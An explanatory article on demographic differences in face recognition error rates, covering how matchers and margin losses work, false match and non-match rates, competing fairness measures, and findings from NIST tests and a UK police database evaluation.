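# Demographic Bias in Face Recognition, and Training on Masked or Altered Faces as a Remedy

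## How a face recognition system decides who is who

A face recognition system is software that compares photographs of faces to determine whether they show the same person. Verification (one-to-one) compares two photographs, as when a phone checks its owner's face against a stored one or a border gate checks a traveller against a passport picture. Identification (one-to-many) searches for one photograph in a database, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots. In 2019, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that most had different error rates for people of different race, sex and age. Such a difference is called a demographic differential when the threshold, the score at which a system declares a match, is the same for every group.

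Some proposed remedies alter the photographs a system learns from. Researchers draw a mask over the lower face, erase patches, add or remove a beard, change a person's apparent race, or mix in computer-generated faces. How much any of this can help depends on where the gap between demographic groups arises, and following one photograph through the system helps locate it.

### From photograph to score

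When a traveller stands at an automatic border gate, a detector program finds the face in the camera image. An alignment program then locates a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the image so that they fall in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five landmarks and cropped each face to a small square of 112 by 112 pixels, a format that many later studies have kept. If a scarf or poor lighting hides part of the face, every later step has to work without that part.

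A neural network next converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in ArcFace) that works like the coordinates of a point. The embeddings of two photographs should be close together if they show the same person and far apart if they show different people. For later comparison, a phone stores the embedding from when its owner enrolled, while a passport chip stores a facial image, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026).

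The system then compares the two embeddings by the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gate opens if the score reaches the threshold.

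Commercial products often rescale the score. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000 as examples. A threshold set for one product therefore means little for another, and often little for a different version of the same product. A score is also not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

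### How the network learns to tell people apart

Engineers train the network on a large collection of photographs, each labelled with the person's identity. A small collection has half a million images of 10,000 people, and the main one that Deng and colleagues used has 5.8 million images of 85,000. During training the network has an extra final layer that holds a "centre" for each person, which is a direction in the same 512-dimensional space as the embeddings. The training program measures the angle between each photograph's embedding and every centre, and uses those angles to compute a loss, a number that grows when the embedding is too close to another person's centre. It then adjusts the network and the centres slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of batches. After training, the engineers discard the final layer. People at a border gate were not in the training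 set and have no centre, so the system can use only their embeddings.

Plain classification of this kind has a weakness. The loss falls to a low level once a photograph lies somewhat nearer to the right centre than to any wrong one. That sorts the training faces correctly but leaves little space between people, and the system will confuse strangers. A margin loss makes the exercise harder. ArcFace adds a fixed angle m to the angle θ_y between a photograph and its own centre before it computes the loss:

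L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

The sum runs over the angles θ_j to all the other centres, and s is a scaling constant. Deng and colleagues set the margin m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and s to 64. Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 65 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, its own centre has the higher cosine, 0.77 against 0.42. With the margin, the photograph is treated as if it lay 69 degrees from its own centre, which lowers that cosine to 0.36, below the wrong centre's 0.42. Training keeps adjusting the angles until the photograph is roughly 29 degrees nearer to its own centre than to any other.

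A fixed margin treats sharp and badly blurred images alike. Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, argued that this is harmful because some training images contain too little information for anyone to identify the person, and a network pushed to classify them anyway will learn to use clothing colour or image resolution instead of the face. AdaFace varies the margin with image quality, giving most weight to hard cases among good images and to easy cases among poor ones, so that training largely ignores unidentifiable images. It estimates quality from the length of the embedding before normalisation, which had a correlation of 0.52 with a standard quality score in a sample of 1,534 training images. Any such rule matters for fairness when one group's photographs are more often badly exposed.

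Applying the same margin to everyone in training does not separate everyone equally well. Wang and Deng (2019), *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with ArcFace on CASIA-WebFace, whose faces are 84.5% Caucasian according to Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018), *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*. They then took people from outside the training set and measured the angle between each person's average embedding and that of the most similar other person in the same group. The mean angle was 65.8 degrees for Caucasian faces, 59.7 for Indian, 58.5 for African and 56.5 for Asian. The Caucasian mean corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.41, and the Asian mean to about 0.55. The imbalance of the training set is a likely cause but not the only possible one, because Wang and Deng still found weaker separation for the non-Caucasian groups when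 they trained on equal numbers.

### Two errors and one threshold

Testers measure a system's accuracy on pairs of photographs. A mated pair shows the same person twice, and a non-mated pair shows two different people (some papers call these "genuine" and "impostor" pairs). The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that the system wrongly classifies as different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that it wrongly classifies as the same person. NIST makes its non-mated pairs from people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Random pairing would make the system look more accurate, because in NIST's search tests false matches are generally ten or more times rarer between groups than within a group.

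Mated pairs mostly score high and non-mated pairs mostly score low, but the tails of the two distributions overlap. A higher threshold therefore rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. The following invented numbers illustrate this trade-off and what happens when one group's scores are slightly higher than another's. In group A, non-mated scores average 0.05 and mated scores average 0.65. In group B, both averages are 0.05 higher. Each set of scores follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for non-mated pairs and 0.10 for mated pairs.

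| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 in 11,300 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| 0.40 | 1 in 165,000 | 1 in 11,300 | 0.62% | 0.13% |

Moving the threshold from 0.35 to 0.40 cuts group A's false matches by a factor of about fifteen and raises its false non-matches more than fourfold. The shift between the groups would be hard to see on a graph, but it gives group B ten times as many false matches as group A at 0.35 and nearly fifteen times as many at 0.40. The ratio grows with the stricter threshold because the false match rate depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where a small shift has the largest proportional effect. Linghu and colleagues point out that operators who want false matches to be very rare set their thresholds in that tail.

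In this example, a separate threshold of 0.40 for group B would give it exactly the error rates that group A has at 0.35. Deployed systems generally apply one threshold to everyone because, as NIST notes, they usually cannot reconfigure themselves according to who is in the photograph.

Real scores show the same pattern. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four matchers, two commercial and two academic, on a set of mugshots. With all four, African-American scores were higher than Caucasian scores for both mated and non-mated pairs, so at a fixed threshold the African-American images had a higher FMR and generally a lower FNMR. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) reports that women's non-mated scores were higher than men's and their mated scores lower, which raises both error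 rates. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes this pattern in Caucasian, African American and Asian faces. *Face Recognition* (Robinson, Livitz and colleagues, 2020), which used a different network and test set, reports about a twofold difference in FMR at one shared threshold.

A study can miss all this if it compares groups in the wrong way. The usual graph for comparing algorithms, the ROC curve, plots the share of mated pairs that a system accepts against its FMR. When each group has its own curve, comparing groups at the same FMR means using a different threshold for each, which the graph does not show. On such curves, two of the four matchers that Krishnapriya and colleagues tested looked better for Caucasian faces and two looked better for African-American faces, although the scores shifted in the same direction in all four.

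Many papers also report d-prime, the distance between two score distributions in units of their spread:

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

The μ are the two means and the σ the two standard deviations. Papers use d-prime to measure two things. One is the separation between mated and non-mated scores, where higher is better because the system distinguishes same from different more cleanly. The other is the gap between two groups' mated scores (or their non-mated scores), where lower is better because the groups' scores are closer together. Albiero and Bowyer report both. On African-American mugshots, the d-prime between mated and non-mated scores was 9.97 for men and 8.32 for women. Between men and women, it was 0.314 for mated scores and 0.458 for non-mated scores.

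A high d-prime between genuine and impostor scores does not show that two groups have equal error rates. The invented groups A and B above both have a d-prime of 6.6, but their FMRs differ tenfold. For one of the academic matchers, Krishnapriya and colleagues calculated nearly equal values of 6.69 for African-American faces and 6.59 for Caucasian faces, despite the shift in their score distributions. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), African-American men had the highest d-prime of four groups, but Caucasian men had the lowest FMR at a fixed threshold. D-prime also assumes bell-shaped distributions, which real scores only roughly follow.

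### How a small gap grows in a database search

False match rates are often so small that a tenfold difference between groups sounds academic. In a database search it is not, because the system has as many chances to err as the database has entries. The relevant error is the false positive identification rate (FPIR): the share of database searches for a person who is not in the database that still return a match. Suppose the search engine compares the photograph with each of N entries, and suppose the comparisons are independent. The chance that one comparison correctly fails to match is 1 − FMR, and all N must do so, which gives

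FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If the database holds one million people, about 9.5% of such searches return a false match for a group with a false match rate (FMR) of one in ten million. For a group with an FMR of one in a million, about 63% do. Nobody would notice the difference between these two rates at a phone's lock screen.

For databases small enough that N times FMR is well below 1, FPIR is roughly equal to that product. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps a list of 500 known cheats and runs its system at an FMR of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would cause five false alarms. If the visitors came from a group with ten times the FMR, there would be fifty a day.

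The makeup of the database also affects who is falsely matched, but a group that makes up a minority of the database can still receive nearly all the false positives. NIST gives the example of a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women in one in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men in one in ten million, and women and men never match each other. Searches for women who are not in the gallery return a false match about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for men who are not in it.

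Real search engines can depart from the formula. Some adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search, so a result depends on the whole database, not just the two photographs being compared. Others arrange the embeddings in a graph or index so that they don't have to make all N comparisons. NIST reports that FPIR stays roughly constant for some engines as the database grows, and it advises testing one-to-many systems separately instead of predicting their behaviour from one-to-one results. Police investigations have often used no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces whatever their scores, so every search for a person who is not in the database returns false candidates that a human reviewer has to rule out.

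### Recognising a person and guessing their sex or age

Software that estimates a person's sex or age from a photograph does a different job from face recognition. It assigns a face to a category without comparing it with another photograph, so mated pairs, FMR and FNMR do not apply. The well-known 2018 study *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs that predict gender from a face image. Its findings are about classification, which Albiero and Bowyer call related to face recognition but distinct from it.

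### The image sets that recur

Studies of demographic differentials repeatedly use the same few image collections. These collections label groups differently, and each study reports its results by its collection's labels.

| Image set | Use | Contents | Groups | Description in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW (Racial Faces in the Wild) | Testing | 6,000 pairs per group, from about 3,000 people in each | African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian | Wang and colleagues |
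| BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) | Testing | 20,000 images of 800 people | Asian, Black, Indian and White, each split equally by sex | Robinson and colleagues |
| MORPH | Testing | Mugshots; 53,231 images of 13,119 people in one cleaned version | Mainly African-American and Caucasian | Krishnapriya and colleagues |
| BUPT-Balancedface | Training | 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities | African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian, about 7,000 people each | Wang and Deng |
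| CASIA-WebFace | Training | About 500,000 images of 10,000 people | 84.5% Caucasian, 11.3% African, 2.6% Asian, 1.6% Indian | Wang and colleagues |

RFW is the most common benchmark and needs the most care to interpret. Wang and colleagues drew its images from a large celebrity collection. They selected Asian and Indian people by listed nationality, and Caucasian and African people with commercial software that estimates race, checking doubtful cases by hand. The labels are approximate, and Linghu and colleagues had to correct a few people who appeared in more than one group. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult, with mated pairs that look different and non-mated pairs that look alike, so error rates on RFW are far higher than in ordinary use. *Frequency Matters* (2025) reports that half of each group's 6,000 pairs are non-mated. One false match among those 3,000 pairs gives an FMR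 of 0.03%, so RFW cannot show how a system behaves at an FMR of one in a million. Many papers instead report the percentage of correct decisions for each group, using a threshold chosen for that group. This hides the effect of a shared threshold, and Linghu and colleagues advise against it.

BFW uses random non-mated pairs, about 85,000 for each of its eight subgroups, and so comes closer to everyday difficulty. MORPH has posed, front-facing photographs against a plain background, which vary much less in pose and setting than celebrity pictures. BUPT-Balancedface, one of the two training sets, lets researchers measure how much of a gap remains when every group has equal numbers. It comes largely from the same celebrity collection as RFW, so Wang and Deng removed the people who appear in both to ensure that a network trained on BUPT-Balancedface is not tested on people from its training data.

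## How unequal error rates are summed up in one number

A test of a face recognition system produces an FMR and an FNMR for every group, so RFW's four groups give eight numbers. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the results page for the agency's continuing one-to-one tests, uses FMRs for 50 groups per algorithm, formed by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Ranking algorithms requires reducing these rates to one number, and researchers have proposed several ways to do it. Some measures subtract one group's error rate from another's and others divide them, and this choice can reverse the ranking.

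### Measures that subtract

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of accuracy, which is how widely the groups' percentages of correct decisions spread around their mean. A value of zero means that all groups have equal accuracy. Because accuracy combines both types of error, a group with many false matches can have the same accuracy as a group with many false non-matches.

To keep the errors apart, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, proposed the fairness discrepancy rate (FDR):

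FDR = 1 − [α · D_FMR + (1 − α) · D_FNMR]

D_FMR is the largest difference in FMR between any two groups at a given threshold, and D_FNMR is the largest difference in FNMR. The evaluator chooses α, a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much false matches count relative to false non-matches. A score of 1 means all groups have the same error rates, and 0 means the greatest possible gap.

In practice, FDR scores cluster near 1. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to NIST's 2019 results for 126 algorithms, and more than 95% of the scores fell between 0.9 and 1. In one of their examples, FNMR ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across groups, and FMR from 0.001% to about 0.05%, a fiftyfold range. With α at 0.5, the FNMR gap lowers the score by only 0.026 and the FMR gap by 0.0002, so the FDR is still 0.97. They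 found that false matches typically supplied half of the penalty only when α reached 0.99.

### Measures that divide

Wang and Deng, whose training set and angle measurements appear above, introduced the skewed error ratio (SER):

SER = (100 − lowest group accuracy) / (100 − highest group accuracy)

It is the worst group's error divided by the best group's, so 1 is perfect and there is no upper limit. In 2021 NIST scientists proposed the inequity rate (IR), which treats the two kinds of error separately:

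IR = (R_FMR)^α · (R_FNMR)^(1 − α)

R_FMR is the highest group FMR divided by the lowest, and R_FNMR is the equivalent for FNMR. For the algorithm with an FDR of 0.97, IR is about 16. At α = 0.5, Howard and colleagues found IR values from 2.4 to 26.4 across the 126 algorithms, a far more useful spread. But IR is undefined if one group has no errors.

Howard and colleagues therefore turned to the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

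G = [n / (n − 1)] · Σ|x_i − x_j| / (2n² · x̄)

Here n is the number of groups, x_i is the error rate of group i, x̄ is the mean of those rates, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of groups. G is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. Their Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE) is a weighted average of two such coefficients:

GARBE = α · G_FMR + (1 − α) · G_FNMR

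GARBE can be computed even when a group has no errors, and it ranged from 0.165 to 0.618 across the 126 algorithms. Although its formula contains a subtraction, G behaves like a ratio because it divides by the mean, so doubling every group's error rate leaves it unchanged.

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) omits the factor n/(n − 1) from its Gini coefficient, so the coefficient cannot exceed 0.75 for four groups. Multiplying the paper's four-group figures by 4/3 makes them comparable with G as defined above.

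### What NIST and the ISO standard use

NIST's one-to-one tables, last updated in March 2025, summarise FMR and FNMR separately. For each, they divide the highest group rate by the lowest, by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n rates). They also give the Gini coefficient and the groups' average distance from the geometric mean on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where 0.3 means that a typical group's rate is about double or half the geometric mean.

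A group with a very high error rate raises the arithmetic mean it is compared with, so its own rate looks less extreme. Suppose nine groups have one false match per million comparisons and a tenth has 100. The tenth group's rate is about 9 times the arithmetic mean but about 63 times the geometric mean. In 2022, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that NIST had found no measure perfectly suited to its results and regarded the highest rate divided by the geometric mean as the leading candidate. At that time, nearly all algorithms had values between 1 and 2 for FNMR, while values for FMR ranged from about 6 to more than 300.

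These values are hard to compare between tests because they depend on the number of groups. If one group has ten times the error rate of all the others, the measure is 3.2 in a test with two groups and 7.9 in a test with ten.

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) now covers ways to summarize unequal error rates. For two groups, it provides for both a difference and a ratio, so false match rates of 1% and 3% are 2 percentage points apart, or differ by a factor of 3. For more than two groups, it provides for the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of the rates, and for the Gini coefficient. NIST describes the latter two measures as mandated by the standard, while Öztürk and colleagues write that it prescribes no single measure of fairness. These descriptions are compatible because a standard can require two measures without choosing one over the other.

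Measures that combine FMR and FNMR, such as FDR, IR and GARBE, have a smaller role in ISO 19795-10. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, described them as "deprecated" in the draft at that time, and the published edition covers their calculation in a non-binding annex. The standard also sets no acceptable level of difference between groups, leaving that to regulators and buyers.

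### How the two kinds of measure disagree

In an invented example, a system makes errors on 2% of one group's pairs and 4% of another's when the photographs are good, and on 20% and 30% when they are poor. For simplicity, each group's FMR and FNMR are equal.

| Measure | Perfect score | Errors of 2% and 4% | Errors of 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in error | 0 | 2 points | 10 points |
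| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0 | 1 point | 5 points |
| FDR (α = 0.5) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| SER | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| IR (α = 0.5) | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest rate over geometric mean | 1 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| GARBE (α = 0.5) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Judged by subtraction, the system has become less fair. Judged by division, it has become fairer. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024), in *Fairness Under Cover*, ran into this contradiction when they tested partly covered faces, and explained it by rewriting SER:

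SER = 1 + (highest error − lowest error) / lowest error

In the invented case, the error rates rise from 2% and 4% to 20% and 30%, so both groups are worse off. The gap between them grows fivefold, but the ratio of the higher error to the lower falls from 2 to 1.5 because the lower error grows tenfold. A ratio of accuracies would instead indicate more inequality, since it falls from 96/98, or 0.98, to 70/80, or 0.88.

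For false non-matches, the difference is usually more informative than the ratio because it shows how many more people are wrongly rejected. Of every 1,000 genuine travellers from each group, the worse-served group has 20 extra rejections in the first case and 100 in the second. For false matches, the difference is almost useless, and the ratio is needed to reveal the problem. In the earlier example of a million-person database, the two groups' FMRs differed by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but one was ten times the other.

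Measures of equality, whether based on differences or ratios, don't measure how accurate a system is. Howard and colleagues point out that a system that rejects every pair is perfectly equal, with an FMR of 0% and an FNMR of 100% in every group. Öztürk and colleagues found something similar when they asked general-purpose AI models that accept images to rate how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. On RFW, the model with the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.02, had an equal error rate (the error at the threshold where FMR and FNMR coincide) of 49%, which is close to chance. The most accurate model had an equal error rate of 29% and a Gini coefficient of 0.29.

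Howard and colleagues plotted accuracy against fairness and discarded every algorithm that another algorithm beat on both. That cut the 126 candidates to nine. One of the nine missed 0.22% of mated pairs and had a GARBE of 0.54, while another missed 0.38% and had a GARBE of 0.37. Choosing between them requires judgement about how the algorithm will be used.

### One threshold or one per group

Once group B in the previous section's invented example has its own threshold, every measure in the table above gives a perfect score, even though the network and the photographs are the same.

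De Freitas Pereira and Marcel argue for a single threshold because separate thresholds treat people differently based on their group, which may be unethical, and would require a deployed system to first work out each person's group, which it could get wrong. They set the threshold on a separate collection of non-mated scores from all groups together. ISO calls the use of separate thresholds "differential treatment" and includes the threshold policy in what a test report covers.

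A single threshold can be chosen in different ways. Mamede and colleagues chose the one that maximised accuracy minus the standard deviation of accuracy, so their choice already favoured equality. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003 for its table of false matches, but 0.00001 for its table of false non-matches. An IR or GARBE calculated from both tables would therefore describe a system running at two thresholds at once.

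### Which strangers to compare

FMR also depends on which pairs of different people testers compare. Like NIST, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel count only non-mated pairs from the same group. They see little point in requiring equal rates for cross-group pairs, because those rarely match falsely.

Random pairing can hide a large gap. Suppose that 90% of the people in a test belong to a majority group with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 within the group, and the other 10% belong to a minority with a within-group FMR of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that no one falsely matches a person from the other group. If a tester compares everyone with random strangers, only a tenth of the comparisons for minority members are with other minority members. Their measured FMR drops to 1 in 100,000, against 0.9 in 100,000 for the majority, so the tenfold gap almost disappears.

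Comparing people only with others in the same demographic group suits tests of a border gate, where an impostor would borrow the passport of someone who looks similar. A database search compares the photograph with everyone in the database, so pairs that cross groups matter too. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) describes false matches between groups as "not insignificant". Howard and colleagues analysed error rates that cover only pairs within groups, and they asked testers to publish the rates for pairs that cross groups.

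### When there are only a few errors to count

A stricter threshold leaves fewer false matches to compare. Suppose a perfectly fair system, with a true FMR of 0.1% for everyone, is tested on RFW's 3,000 non-mated pairs per group. Each group should average three false matches, but the counts will vary by chance. If the pairs are independent, at least one of the four groups will have no false matches in nearly one test in five, which makes the ratio of the highest FMR to the lowest undefined. In about two tests in three, the ratio will be either undefined or at least 3, which a tester could mistake for serious bias.

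Öztürk and colleagues ran into this limit with a sample of another image set, IJB-C, that contained only 670 comparisons between African faces. At an overall FMR of 0.1%, the ratio of FMRs between ethnic groups was infinite for every model that could reach a rate that low, although the largest gap in FMR was about 0.2 percentage points.

A few errors can also decide which of two real networks ranks as fairer. Mamede and colleagues trained the same network design on BUPT-Balancedface and on BUPT-GlobalFace, a larger set from the same source whose racial mix follows the world's population. On uncovered RFW photographs, the GlobalFace network was fairer by standard deviation, SER, FDR and GARBE, but clearly less fair by IR, which was 4.9 against 3.0 for the Balancedface network. The GlobalFace network's FMR for Caucasian faces was only 0.23%, about seven false matches in 3,000 pairs, and dividing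 by such a small number raised its IR.

For these reasons, one operating point is rarely enough. In de Freitas Pereira and Marcel's simulated unfair system, FDR fell from 0.96 at a target FMR of 1 in 1,000 to 0.75 at 1 in 100,000, as the worst group's FNMR rose from 7% to 61%. The ISO standard covers uncertainty and sample size as well as the measures themselves. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) proposes avoiding thresholds by comparing the score distributions. This uses every score instead of a few errors but, like d-prime, can miss a difference in the far tail.

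### Who decides which group a person belongs to

All these measures depend on how the tester divides people into groups. Suppose three groups of equal size have error rates of 2%, 6% and 10%, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.44. If the tester merges the first and third groups, the two resulting groups each have an error rate of 6% and the coefficient falls to zero. Howard and colleagues warn that a developer could merge groups this way to make a system look fair, and they recommend that every report state the grouping variables and group sizes.

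The demographic labels come from different sources. Police officers assign them in the mugshot records used to compare 126 algorithms. NIST's one-to-many test has no data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and includes only countries with little recent migration from other continents. About 0.2% of the people in that test's database have photographs with different entries for sex. ISO recommends collecting group membership along with the photographs, and it requires that sex come from self-report or DNA.

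ISO also advises against inferring a person's group from the face image. If the lens distorts a face, the distortion can affect both the label and the similarity score, creating a link between group and error that comes only from the camera. RFW's African and Caucasian labels could have this problem because they come largely from software that estimates race from photographs.

Some researchers prefer to sort people by skin tone because it is more directly related to one cause of error. NIST lists under-exposure of dark skin and over-exposure of fair skin among the factors that raise FNMR. Sorting by tone also avoids racial categories, which mean different things in different countries. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types and was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and describes how skin looks.

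Skin tone is hard to label consistently. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), annotators placed people on the Monk scale under a strict written protocol. On a check sample of 1,000 people, they chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Strong light can make a person at the darkest tone, 10, look like a 3, so the researchers gave each person one label for all of their photographs. This also prevents a badly lit photograph from moving its subject into a darker group.

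Software can calculate tone directly from pixels with a formula called the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*] × 180/π

L* is lightness and b* is position on the blue-yellow axis. The formula leaves out the red-green axis, and Matias and colleagues report that it produces systematic errors outside colour-calibrated conditions.

Skin tone also misses much of what causes false matches. NIST attributes them mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, which remains even in pristine images. Many East Asian and European faces would fall on the same step of the Monk scale, but Wang and Deng found that the Asian faces in their data were the most crowded together and the Caucasian faces the furthest apart. A test that grouped faces only by skin tone would average the results for these two groups.

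Measurements of the face itself, such as the width of the eye opening, could come closer to the cause. But ISO points out that if a tester takes them from the same photograph that the system compares, the camera again influences both the label and the score.

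## What tests of deployed and commercial systems have found

### NIST's 2019 report

Most later work on demographic differentials starts from NIST's test of 189 algorithms, published in December 2019 as Interagency Report 8280. NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the country. The mugshot records list each person's race, but for the other collections NIST relied on country of birth instead.

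False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application photographs, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for African-American and Asian people. Women had higher false match rates than men across algorithms and collections, but the gap between the sexes was smaller than the gap between races.

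The group with the highest false non-match rate (FNMR) depended on the photographs. On the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest FNMRs and Black people the lowest. On the lower-quality border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest FNMRs, especially older people. The two collections contain different people, which limits the comparison. Still, if a group does best in one setting and worst in another, the cause is more likely to be the camera than the faces.

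Some algorithms did not follow this pattern. Several from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. NIST could not detect demographic differences in the false positive rates of some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms. One-to-many algorithms can adjust each score based on the others from the same search, which one-to-one algorithms cannot do.

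### NIST's tables of March 2025

NIST last updated its demographic tables for one-to-one algorithms on 5 March 2025. It measures false match rates by comparing pairs of high-quality frontal portraits, and false non-match rates by comparing medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits. Because the false match tests use good photographs, poor photography cannot explain most of the gaps between groups in those rates. NIST attributes the gaps to similarity scores that run higher for one group than another, and names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause. Poor photography does explain many false non-matches. For example, a camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall or very short traveller captures the face at an angle.

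The false match table also helps show where an algorithm's false match rates differ between groups. It compares people born in East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with people born in Eastern Europe, women with men, and people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35. The false non-match table covers only region of birth.

According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. If the men's rate were one in ten million, the women's would be about one in 28,000. These groups are the extremes that any test with as many groups as NIST's will turn up, so most pairs of groups differ by much less.

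Such gaps grow in a database search, and British police run thousands of those every month.

### The British police database

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of an independent test that the Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in police custody, and that forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month. An officer submits a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, and the software returns a list of similar custody photographs. A trained operator and then an investigating officer compare the faces by eye. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and must look for other evidence before acting on it.

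The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial search software. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. The adults came from agencies for actors and extras, those under 18 came from the police cadets, and all stated their own ethnicity. The photographs were custody-style portraits, selfies, and indoor and outdoor pictures taken with phones and digital cameras.

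The laboratory placed one portrait of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. It then searched for the volunteers using their other 3,513 photographs. To measure false positives, it searched with all 3,914 photographs of the volunteers, each time removing that person's portrait from the database.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns false candidates when the person isn't in the database, so the laboratory repeated the analysis at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9. The table shows the FPIR and the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.

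| Group | TPIR at 0.9 | TPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| All | 91.9% | 99.0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it missed 17% of Black men, compared with 1% of Asian men. At 0.8 it missed very few people from any group, but it produced false positives. The false positive rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so the combined rate of 5.5% for Black subjects is not representative of either group. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, at 5.3% compared with 3.0% for women, though that difference could be due to chance.

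Asian subjects had the highest TPIR and a raised FPIR, as one would expect if all their scores ran a little high. A stricter threshold for them would correct much of the difference. Black subjects, by contrast, had more missed matches at a threshold of 0.9 and more false positives at 0.8, so moving their threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

False positives also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 5.2% for subjects aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. This contrasts with the 358-fold figure, in which older women had the high rate. One possible reason is that three-quarters of the photographs in the database showed people aged 40 or younger, so older volunteers had fewer strangers of similar age to be falsely matched with.

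The test was large enough to show the direction of the gaps but not their exact size. The White rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points, which is what a single false positive would produce, so the 137-fold ratio between Black and White subjects could easily have been much smaller or larger. The 9.9% rate for Black women rests on 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points. At the lower thresholds, where there are many more errors, the order of the three ethnic groups stays the same. The ratio between Black and White subjects shrinks to about 10 at 0.75 and to 4.4 at 0.7, while the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 39.

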